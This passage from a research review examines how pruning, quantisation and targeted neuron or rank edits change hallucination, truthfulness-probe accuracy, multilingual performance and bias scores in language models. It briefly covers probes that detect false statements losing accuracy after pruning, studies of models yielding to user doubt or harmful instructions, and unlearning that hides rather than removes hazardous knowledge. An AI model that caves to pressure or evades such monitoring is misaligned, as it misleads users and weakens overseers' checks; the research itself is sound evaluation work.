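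However, the truthfulness score is a poor guide to factual knowledge. After SparseGPT pruning in the 2:4 pattern, Llama-3.1-8B scored close to chance on MMLU's academic questions but kept 84% of its truthfulness score. The model must be able to earn points on some of the component tests by guessing or by using abilities that need little knowledge. On HaluEval, one of the hallucination tests, changing only the scoring rule can reverse the apparent effect of compression.

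### Whether a model's internal signals of falsehood survive

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a network is processing a true or a false statement by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its activations. Such a probe could warn users about false answers if it still works after pruning.

Fu and colleagues tested this with simple statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and their negations. They ran each statement through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the activations at the last token in layer 12, where true and false statements were easiest to separate. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, using the pruned model's own activations for both.

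They used four kinds of probe. Logistic regression learns a weight for each activation. Mass mean uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. CCS is trained on pairs of opposite statements without labels showing which is true. TTPD, the most reliable of the four, accounts for whether a statement is negated. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 sets of statements, with all the pruned models at 50% sparsity.

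| Probe | Dense | Wanda | OWL | TPLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
| Mass mean | 90.2% | 74.9% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| CCS | 82.2% | 55.2% | 57.3% | 60.2% |
| TTPD | 93.2% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 87.9% |

Every probe became less accurate after pruning, and CCS was little better than chance. The loss began well before 50% sparsity. On negated statements about cities, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 73.3% when Wanda removed 40% of the weights, and to 72.2% at 50%.

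Fu and colleagues use "lie detection" and "hallucination detection" interchangeably, which hides an ambiguity. If pruning has removed a model's information about where Bhopal is, no probe can detect from its activations whether a statement about the city's location is true. The model isn't lying in that case, because it has no correct answer to conceal. Lower probe accuracy could therefore mean that the model has lost facts, that it represents truth differently from topic to topic, or both.

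The city statements suggest that lost facts are not the whole explanation. On the negated versions, the mass-mean probe was still 95.2% accurate after pruning with Wanda, so the model must have kept most of the relevant facts. Logistic regression was only 72.2% accurate on the same statements, which shows that a probe trained on other topics could no longer detect this information reliably. People who monitor a model with a probe should therefore retest the probe after pruning, even if the model still answers well.

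The last two columns of the table show attempts to limit the damage by pruning some layers more lightly than others. The researchers first tried removing fewer weights from the layers that best separated true statements from false ones. This did slightly worse than ordinary Wanda with every probe, perhaps because it removed too many important weights from the early layers.

OWL, an existing method, protects layers with many outliers, meaning weights whose Wanda score is more than five times the layer's average. **TPLO** (Truthful Pruning aligned by Layer-wise Outliers), the method that Fu and colleagues propose, combines the two ideas in three steps:

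1. Set each layer's sparsity according to how well the layer separates true statements from false ones.
2. Replace the values for the first ten layers with those from OWL.
3. Shift all the values by the same amount so that the average sparsity is 50%.

TPLO was better than Wanda with all four probes, but OWL alone accounts for much of the gain. With TTPD, the best probe, TPLO beat OWL by only 0.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B and scored lower on Llama-2 13B, at 87.2% to OWL's 88.4%. The researchers also chose how many early layers to replace by looking at plots for each model, so the method would need adjusting for each new model.

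TPLO also did slightly less damage than Wanda to written TruthfulQA answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered truthfully 57.0% of the time after pruning with TPLO, compared with 55.1% after pruning with Wanda. The TPLO figure rose to 57.9% when half of the calibration text came from a version of TruthfulQA that GPT-4o had expanded. That text contained the test questions and their correct answers, so the extra gain is weak evidence of how the model would handle other questions.

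### Admitting ignorance or guessing

When a pruned model can no longer answer a question correctly, it can either decline to answer or give a false answer, and accuracy does not distinguish the two. Suppose a dense model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 10. One pruned version gets 45 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 25, while another gets 45 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 10. Both pruned versions are 45% accurate, but the second gives 50% more false answers than the first.

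Multiple-choice tests can't detect this difference because they force the model to choose an answer. The written TruthfulQA answers give some indirect evidence. Fu and colleagues instructed the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, and included that reply to "What is the square root of banana?" as an example. They told GPT-4o to count such replies as uninformative. TruthfulQA normally treats them as truthful, since they assert nothing false.

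The pruned models were both less truthful and less informative. The share of untruthful answers rose from 39.9% to 44.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.2% to 39.9% for Llama-2 13B. The models may also have declined to answer more often when they had lost a fact, but that alone would have made them less informative without making them less truthful.

The uninformative answers also include more than admissions of ignorance. GPT-4o judged 72.5% of the dense Llama-3.1-8B's answers uninformative but only 60.1% truthful, so at least 12.4% must have been judged both uninformative and untruthful. After pruning with Wanda, that minimum was 21.2%. Such answers might be irrelevant or garbled. A proper test would count correct answers, wrong answers and explicit refusals separately, especially on questions that the dense model could answer and the pruned one could not.

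Developers could instead make a model decline to answer whenever its confidence is below a threshold. But Tropeano and colleagues found that removing attention layers often made confidence calibration worse. A threshold that worked for the dense model may therefore let through more wrong answers after pruning, and developers would have to set it again.

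## Removing selected neurons to reduce hallucination

Wanda and SparseGPT delete the weights that matter least on the calibration text, whether or not those weights are related to false answers. Some researchers instead look for the parts of a network linked to errors and change only those, much as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro switched off attention heads to suppress memorised text. These edits change so little of the network that they save almost no memory. They can reduce hallucination without other harm only if the model doesn't rely on the same parts for true answers.

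### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the feed-forward layers of six open models for neurons that are more active when the model gives a false answer. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly rather than declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that gave the answer, to separate them from filler such as "The answer is".

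For every neuron, the researchers measured its share of the layer's output at each token:

contribution of neuron j = ‖output of neuron j alone‖ / ‖output of the whole layer‖

They averaged this over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct responses. The training used an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The neurons with positive coefficients are the "H-neurons", or hallucination-associated neurons.

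The table shows how accurately these neurons identified false answers, compared with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | Share of neurons selected | TriviaQA, random → selected | BioASQ, random → selected | NonExist, random → selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
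| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 61.7% → 78.4% | 59.4% → 75.5% | 80.9% → 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.001% | 61.1% → 81.0% | 52.8% → 69.5% | 57.4% → 86.6% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.010% | 62.0% → 76.9% | 56.0% → 71.0% | 56.9% → 71.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.018% | 65.2% → 83.6% | 61.8% → 72.0% | 58.2% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.002% | 56.1% → 70.1% | 52.9% → 66.0% | 50.6% → 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.001% | 68.4% → 82.7% | 66.9% → 74.3% | 69.6% → 96.7% |

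In all six models, under 0.1% of neurons can predict hallucination. In Gemma-3 4B, the selected neurons make up 0.010% of the total, or about 35 out of 348,160. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons predicted hallucination 14 to 20 points better than random ones. They failed only in Llama-3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where they did worse than both random neurons and guessing.

Information about false answers seems to be spread widely, including among the other 99.9% of neurons, though some neurons carry more of it than others. A handful of random neurons scored 56–68% on TriviaQA, where guessing would score 50% because half of the test answers were false.

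An accuracy of 80% is also less useful than it sounds when most answers are correct. Suppose one answer in ten is false, and a detector catches 80% of false answers but wrongly flags 20% of correct ones. Among 1,000 answers, it flags 80 false ones and 180 correct ones, so more than two-thirds of its warnings are mistaken.

### What changing their activity does

A neuron can predict an error without causing it, so Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by factors from 0 (switched off) to 3. They expected the neurons to drive what they call over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this account, a model that invents an answer is giving the user what the question seems to demand. They tested four forms of it:

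- accepting a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- adopting false information from the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer when the user doubts it
- following harmful instructions

Compliance generally rose with the neurons' activity on all four tests, though not steadily in every model. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, as the plotted quantities suggest, switching the neurons off would reduce compliance by only about 3 points.

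Some of this compliance is desirable. In the second test, following a text that contradicts what the model learned in training counts as a fault, but Jin, Clement and colleagues counted the same behaviour as a success when they tested how well models use the prompt. An edit that makes a model rely less on its prompt may therefore help it resist misinformation but also make its summaries less faithful to the source document, which is the failure that Chrysostomou and colleagues measured.

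The four tests also do not measure how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough, because the edit has to leave the model helpful. To allow for this when choosing the neurons, they had set the penalty strength so that the model still did well on TriviaQA with those neurons suppressed, but other abilities could still suffer.

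The neurons appear to form before instruction training. Classifiers trained on the instruction-tuned models also worked on the corresponding base models, and instruction training had changed most of the neurons relatively little. Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is pre-training, which rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true.

### Replications and criticism in 2026

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it. They report detection as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. With four to nine neurons, detection in Gemma 3 4B reached 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

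The prediction result therefore replicates, but Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model always declined to answer would enter the "hallucinated" group. Gao and colleagues had excluded such questions. Some of the neurons in the replication may detect that the model is declining to answer rather than making something up.

The results of changing the neurons' activity are much weaker. The table shows the share of answers that were correct.

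| Model and test | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching off the neurons made both models slightly less accurate. Doubling their activity did too, which would be unexpected if the neurons simply pushed the model towards falsehood. Cavus and colleagues say that switching them off had a statistically significant effect, larger than that of switching off random neurons. However, their significance test compares the edited model with the unchanged one, and on TriviaQA, making the same change to random neurons caused more than half as much loss in accuracy. On BioASQ, changing random neurons moved accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as far as changing the selected ones, and in the opposite direction.

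As with pruned models, lower accuracy does not prove that the edited models gave more false answers. They may have refused more often, and refusals count as incorrect here. Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities, and they note that general damage to the model could explain their result.

Their main criticism is that when two neurons rise and fall together, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and discard the other more or less arbitrarily, because either one is enough for prediction. Of the 22 neurons selected across three searches in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron.

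Resampling the training data also changed the selection. The average overlap between two selections (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one) was between 0.45 and 0.69. For example, two sets of eight neurons that share five have an overlap of 5/11, or about 0.45. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

Correlation between neurons matters more for removing them than for using them to detect hallucination. A detector works equally well with any neuron in a correlated group. Deleting one neuron may change little, because the others still carry the signal, and deleting the whole group also removes more of their other functions.

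Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether neurons that predict hallucination in one field also predict it in another. They trained detectors in six fields for five models with three to eight billion parameters. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.783 in the field they were trained on and 0.563 in a different one. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the neurons.

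That conclusion may go too far, because several of the six tests have little to do with hallucination as people usually understand it. They include judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and spotting vulnerable code, and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. Detectors transferred better among the three sets of factual questions that Cavus and colleagues used, with an average AUROC of 0.73 on a set they were not trained on. A detector for false factual answers may therefore work on other factual questions but miss errors in judging the sentiment of financial news.

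### Simplifying selected weight matrices

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, edited whole weight matrices instead of neurons. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components in order of size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in the layer's output, each v is a direction in its input, and each σ is the size of the component. LASER keeps the largest components of one matrix and drops the rest, often more than four-fifths of them. The researchers tried many combinations of layer, matrix and number of components on a fifth of the test questions, then applied the best one to the remaining questions without further training.

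| Test | GPT-J | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts from Wikipedia) | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
| HotPotQA (harder questions, longer answers) | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |

GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, improved substantially on CounterFact. Its training text is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how many passages mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. The largest gains came on facts that appeared rarely in that text. GPT-J also answered more consistently when they reworded questions it had already answered correctly. Simplifying late feed-forward layers helped most, while simplifying early ones did harm.

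This seems to contradict Merullo and colleagues' finding that removing low-curvature components from late feed-forward layers damaged recall of rare facts most. Part of the explanation is that LASER searches for an edit that improves the score on a particular test and discards edits that lower it. Recall of common facts also had less room to improve, because the model already got them right more often.

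The wrong answers that LASER corrected were frequently not false statements at all. GPT-J often continued the question with a word such as "the" or "of". Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, give an example from Pythia-1B, with the prompt "Madrid is located in":

| Next word | Before LASER | After LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| Spain | 7.9% | 30.0% |
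| a | 6.9% | 0.2% |

"Spain" was already the model's second choice for the next word. A test that checks only that word marks "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain" wrong, even though the sentence is correct. Some of LASER's gain on CounterFact therefore probably comes from the model giving the answer sooner rather than hallucinating less.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect with a small artificial task. After a trigger word, the model should repeat a word from earlier in the text, but half the time during training a meaningless noise word follows the trigger instead. In a two-layer transformer, the second feed-forward layer learned to predict the noise word, and attention learned to find the correct one. When the researchers removed that feed-forward layer, the model predicted the correct word with a probability of about 98%. Late feed-forward layers in real models may similarly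 favour common word pairs such as "in the".

Sharma and colleagues chose a separate edit for each model and test, so the results in the table do not come from a single improved model. GPT-J's perplexity on its training text rose from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, depending on which matrix they simplified. Llama-2's TruthfulQA result of 56.2% is doubtful because RoBERTa, a much smaller model, got exactly the same score both with and without LASER. In all three cases, the model may have favoured the same answer almost every time.

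The benefit disappears when researchers use low-rank approximation to shrink a whole model. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) compares four ways of deciding how far to simplify each matrix. With 90% of the parameters kept, the best way lowered Llama-2 7B's score on NQ-Open from 26.0% to 22.1% and Llama-3 8B's from 29.0% to 19.6%. Simplifying every matrix at the same rate lowered both scores below 4%.

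### Removing capabilities and training without unstable neurons

Selective pruning applies the idea of targeted removal to a whole capability, such as writing code. It compares how much each neuron matters for that capability with how much it matters for everything else:

score = importance for the target capability / importance for general performance

The method removes the neurons with the highest scores first. If a neuron has an importance of 0.6 for code and 0.1 for other text, its score is 6. A neuron with an importance of 0.9 for both has a score of 1 and is kept, even though it matters more for code than the first neuron does. Experiments with this method found specialised neurons in both the feed-forward and attention layers.

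Hallucination is harder to target by pruning than coding ability is. Code and ordinary prose are different inputs, so a researcher can measure a neuron's importance for each. But true and false answers about someone's birthplace come from the same kind of question, and the model may use many of the same neurons for both.

Individual neurons also serve more than one purpose. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly linked to one concept respond to others, though often at different levels of activity, and proposes changing a neuron only within the relevant range. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a computer program called John the Ripper. Deleting it could affect two unrelated facts, but it might affect neither,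 because they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

In *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 models that fall into repetition in up to 95% of attempts when asked for long factual lists, such as all 88 constellations. They report that editing one neuron can fix these loops, but think such an edit probably can't cure the wider problem. Altering a handful of neurons can also cripple a model's language abilities, as Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*.

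A model may still have knowledge that it no longer gives in its answers. In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous information. They found that most of these methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

*Hallucination Detox* uses sensitive neuron dropout, which switches off the neurons whose activity varies most on a chosen dataset during training, in the hope of making the model's behaviour more stable. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In tests on Pythia models, sensitive neuron dropout reportedly improved reliability by up to 40% compared with normal training.

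That figure is a best case, and it partly depends on what "reliability" measures. The method uses a faster version of EigenScore, a hallucination score based on how much a model's internal states differ between repeated answers to one question. A model that gives the same false answer every time would score well. The results are also weak evidence about pruning a finished model, which can't move a function to other neurons as a network in training can.

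### Few active neurons, many needed ones

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from November 2026 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) by only 2.9%, which might seem to show that most neurons are dispensable.

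They chose the weakest activations afresh each time, whereas pruning deletes the same neurons for every input. Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons and needs 100 of them for each token. If it needs the same 100 every time, the other 900 can be removed, but if the 100 vary from token to token, it may be impossible to remove any.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the measurement to 23 open models, asking how many neurons each had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

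| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 → 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 → 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 → 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 → 170,000 |

The 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6 is low partly because it excludes one expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including that expert, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule.

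If processing each token required a random 21.5% of the neurons, less than 1% (0.785²⁰) would still be unused after 20 tokens. Neuron use in real networks is not random, and some neurons are active far more often than others. But removing neurons permanently does more damage than skipping them token by token. In Sun and colleagues' tests, deleting half the weights of Llama-2 7B with Wanda raised its loss by 14%. This is only a rough comparison with skipping neurons, because the models differ and Wanda removed weights rather than neurons.

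Skipping neurons that are inactive for a given token could save computation, but the model would have to keep them all for use on other tokens. To identify neurons a developer could delete permanently, researchers would have to record which ones remain unnecessary across a body of text large and varied enough to include rare facts.

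## Less common languages and social groups

Calibration text is usually English, so pruning may remove weights that a model needs for Bengali or Yoruba. Pruning could harm small social groups in a similar way, but social bias is harder to measure than accuracy in a language, because a model that guesses or declines to answer can seem fairer than one that works properly.

### How English calibration text can harm other languages

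Wanda's score for a weight depends on the norm of its input feature on the calibration text, which usually comes from C4's English web pages. Suppose a feature is 0.1 on every English token and 2 on every Bengali token. Over 262,144 English tokens, its norm is about 51, compared with 256 for a feature that is 0.5 on every token. If 5% of the calibration tokens were Bengali, the first feature's norm would be about 234, and every weight on it would score more than four times as high.

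SparseGPT has the same weakness. GPTQ and AWQ also use calibration text, but only to decide how to round the weights.

How much harm comes from calibrating on mostly English text depends on how far languages share weights. If a model uses mostly the same weights for English and Bengali, English text will protect most of the weights Bengali needs. Models are also less certain in languages with little training text, and compression changes uncertain answers more often than confident ones. A less common language could therefore suffer even if the calibration text were balanced across languages.

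### Accuracy by language

Von Rad and colleagues tested their compressed models on Global-MMLU-Lite, which has four-option academic questions in English and 14 other languages. They used C4 as calibration text for pruning. Removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with Wanda lowered its average accuracy from 56.00% to 40.68%.

The study found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text. For example, after pruning with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, Llama-3.1-8B kept 54% of its score in well-resourced languages and 59% in the others. But these figures aren't corrected for guessing, which inflates retention most where the original score was lowest. The next table shows how much of the above-chance score each version kept, calculated from the scores for individual languages. "Nine" stands for Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. "Five"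 stands for Bengali, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba, which the study classes as low-resource.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, English | Llama, nine | Llama, five | Qwen2.5-7B, English | Qwen, nine | Qwen, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% | 75% | 54% | 30% | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 82% | 72% | 55% | 89% | 85% | 75% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 39% | 21% | 14% | 68% | 44% | 30% |
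| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 51% | 36% | 25% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84% | 76% | 83% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 93% | 93% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 92% |

In all eight pruned models, accuracy fell least in English and most in the five low-resource languages. Quantisation did not affect the languages in a consistent order. In Yoruba, 50% Wanda pruning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 35.25% to 22.75%, which is no better than guessing.

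This pattern fits the calibration explanation but doesn't prove it, since the dense models were also weaker in the five low-resource languages. A direct test would compress the same model with calibration text in different languages. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) did this for quantisation, using a method that estimates from calibration text which weights to round most carefully. On Llama 3.3 70B, English calibration text did not disproportionately lower scores in other languages, and calibration text in other languages brought no significant improvement. This is weak evidence about pruning, because pruning deletes weights instead of rounding them.

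Von Rad and colleagues also report a combined "multilingual and cultural" score, but it is a poor guide to performance by language because half of it comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. For example, the 8-bit SmoothQuant version of Llama-3.1-8B has a combined score of 82%. It kept 92% of its accuracy on Global-MMLU-Lite but only 72% on BBQ.

### What human readers notice

Multiple-choice tests may miss damage to the quality of written answers. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested quantised models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. For methods that needed calibration text, they used 128 English samples. They also asked native speakers of five languages to compare the quantised and original models' responses to the same prompts.

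Quantizing the largest model to 4 bits lowered its scores on automatic tests by an average of 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese. In the human evaluation, its scores fell by 16.6% in French and 16.0% in Japanese. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage.

However, test scores measure accuracy, while the human raters chose the response they preferred. If quantisation made every response slightly clumsier but no less accurate, raters could still prefer the original model in most comparisons. The raters noticed a difference, but their choices don't show that the model became 16% less accurate.

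On automatic tests, the largest model lost 1.9% in languages with non-Latin scripts and 0.7% in those with Latin scripts. A model with eight billion parameters lost 3.7% and 3.0%. But the human raters found about as much damage in French as in Japanese.

Quantisation did not make the models answer in the wrong language. The largest model replied in the language of the prompt 99.2% of the time both before and after 4-bit quantisation. Quantisation had a larger effect on mathematics, where a model with 35 billion parameters solved 49.8% of translated school problems before 4-bit quantisation and 43.3% after.

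### Translation models trained on little text

In *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker, 2021), pruning sometimes helped. The researchers trained a separate 60-million-weight model to translate English into each of four languages (Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German), so the languages did not compete for weights. They gradually removed each model's smallest weights during training.

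The training text came from religious magazines. It contained 1.9 million sentence pairs for German but only about 212,000 for Hausa, so the researchers also trained every model on 200,000 pairs to make the languages comparable. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a reference version.

At 50–80% sparsity, every model kept at least 95% of its dense BLEU score. At 90% sparsity and above, scores fell more sharply on a test set of randomly chosen sentences than on one of common sentences. Ahia and colleagues conclude that pruning disproportionately harms infrequent sentences, but their closer analysis of German gave mixed results. For sentences made up of less frequent words, 90% sparsity lowered BLEU from 31.41 to 29.45 in the common test set but raised it from 22.35 to 23.08 in the random one.

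Pruning helped most clearly on other kinds of text, such as software documentation, Wikipedia and translations of the Quran. When trained on 200,000 pairs, models with 90% sparsity did better than dense ones in all four languages. The advantage disappeared when the German model was trained on its full training set.

Reduced memorisation probably explains this. On the German training sentences with less frequent words, the dense model scored 62.04 and the sparse one 24.93, yet their scores on new sentences were close. Much of what the dense model had learned about its training text didn't help it with new text. The classical argument for pruning predicts this benefit, and this network had far too little varied text for its size. The result doesn't carry over to a finished language model that a developer prunes without retraining.

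Human readers saw little difference between the dense and the 90% sparse models. They rated 500 translations for each language and test set on a six-point scale, and the averages differed by at most 0.14. Ratings slightly favoured the dense model for German and the sparse one for Igbo. These translations came from the same religious magazines as the training text, so the ratings don't confirm the gains on other text.

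### What a bias test counts

Most studies of bias in compressed language models use BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Each question describes two people from different social groups and offers three answers: either person or "unknown". In ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, if the text says only that a man and a woman attended an engineering event, the right answer to "Who is the engineer?" is "unknown". In the other questions, the text identifies the person, so "unknown" is wrong.

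The next table shows how three invented models might answer 90 ambiguous questions.

| Model | "Unknown" | Stereotyped person | Other person | Stereotyped minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working model with some bias | 70 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Model that always answers "unknown" | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that guesses | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

A model that always answers "unknown" makes no errors here, but it would fail every question whose text gives the answer. A model that guesses gives twice as many stereotyped answers as the working model, but it no longer chooses the stereotyped person more often than the other person. A researcher would therefore conclude that bias had doubled if they counted stereotyped answers, but that it had vanished if they used the last column.

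Accuracy on BBQ is similarly ambiguous, because a drop shows a loss of ability but not whether the new mistakes favour stereotypes. Von Rad and colleagues found that 50% Wanda pruning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.15% to 50.47%. With the 2:4 pattern it fell to 37.33%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 83.12% to 79.36% at 50% sparsity, but to 49.48% with the 2:4 pattern.

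### Stereotyped answers after pruning

*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) counted stereotyped answers directly. The study pruned three models and gave each version 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times. The table compares the dense models with versions that had 70% of their weights removed by the pruning method Wanda. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Model | Version | "Unknown" | Stereotyped person | Other person |
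|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | Dense | 92.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Wanda, 70% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 33.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Dense | 60.5% | 28.2% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Wanda, 70% | 26.5% | 40.5% | 33.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Dense | 79.8% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Wanda, 70% | 27.0% | 38.1% | 34.9% |

All three models gave more stereotyped answers after pruning, but answers naming the other person rose even more. Gemma's answers split almost exactly into thirds, as random guessing would produce. At 70% sparsity, the models mainly lost the ability to identify questions that had no answer. This is a serious fault in a model used to judge people, but it is different from a stronger preference for stereotyped answers.

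Rath and Maliakkal also report that after 70% pruning, models gave at least one stereotyped answer to 47–59% of the questions on which their dense versions never gave one. Guessing could produce this result too. A model that guessed independently on each of the five attempts would give at least one stereotyped answer to 87% of questions, and one that repeated the same guess every time would do so for 33%.

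The result for Mistral at 50% sparsity is more worrying, and perplexity barely reflected it. Perplexity rose only from 4.37 to 4.52, while the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, which is too high to be explained by guessing among three options. On questions about age, 61.7% of the answers were stereotyped, so the model chose the stereotyped person more often than the other person.

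In the other two models, the stereotyped share did not rise at 50% sparsity. It stayed at 6.5% for Gemma and fell from 14.9% to 14.4% for Phi. Moderate pruning also did little to increase bias in the image classifiers that Iofinova and colleagues studied.

Rath and Maliakkal argue that Wanda is more dangerous than cruder methods because it preserves fluent language but removes the weights that help a model withhold judgement. They did not test this mechanism, and their comparison of methods supports the claim only for Mistral. When they removed half of Phi's weights by magnitude, stereotyped answers rose to 32–35% in all five question categories, compared with 9–22% with Wanda.

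### Lower bias through abstention

Some studies find that compression reduces bias. Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, examined quantisation and distillation, but not pruning. Measured bias rose with model size and training time, while quantisation tended to limit it. The best trade-off came at about 20% of the original training time, so the result may not apply to fully trained models. It also comes mainly from BERT and RoBERTa, which are much older and smaller than current language models.

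*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) examines whether such reductions reflect fairer answers or more frequent use of "unknown". The researchers quantised ten models from three families in five ways and tested them on both kinds of BBQ question. Of the 50 quantised models, 26 gave fewer biased answers than their originals. Twenty of those 26 also chose "unknown" more often when the text gave the answer, which the researchers call over-abstention.

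In one question, a Hispanic truck driver pays with a Black Amex card and an African truck driver uses a SNAP card, which provides food assistance. The question asks who has an exclusive credit card. The original SmolLM2-1.7B wrongly chose the African driver, while an 8-bit version answered that it couldn't be determined. The 8-bit version avoided the biased answer but was still wrong, because the text states that the Hispanic driver used the Black Amex card.

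Across all questions, that 8-bit version gave 15.1 percentage points fewer biased answers, partly because it correctly answered "unknown" more often (up 11.3 points) and partly because it abstained more often when it should have answered (up 16.0 points). Accuracy hardly changed, going from 43.3% to 42.9%.

Quantisation can also make models less cautious. The 4-bit version of Qwen3 1.7B gave biased answers 3.2 points more often and over-abstained less. In Rath and Maliakkal's experiment, pruning to 70% sparsity also made "unknown" answers much less common, so compression doesn't consistently make models more cautious.

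Paxton and colleagues then took questions that models had answered with "unknown" and removed that option, so the models had to choose a person. Their choices varied more by social category than by model. The pattern across categories was almost the same before and after 4-bit quantisation, with correlations between 0.975 and 0.992. Quantisation apparently changed the models' readiness to abstain more than their underlying preferences.

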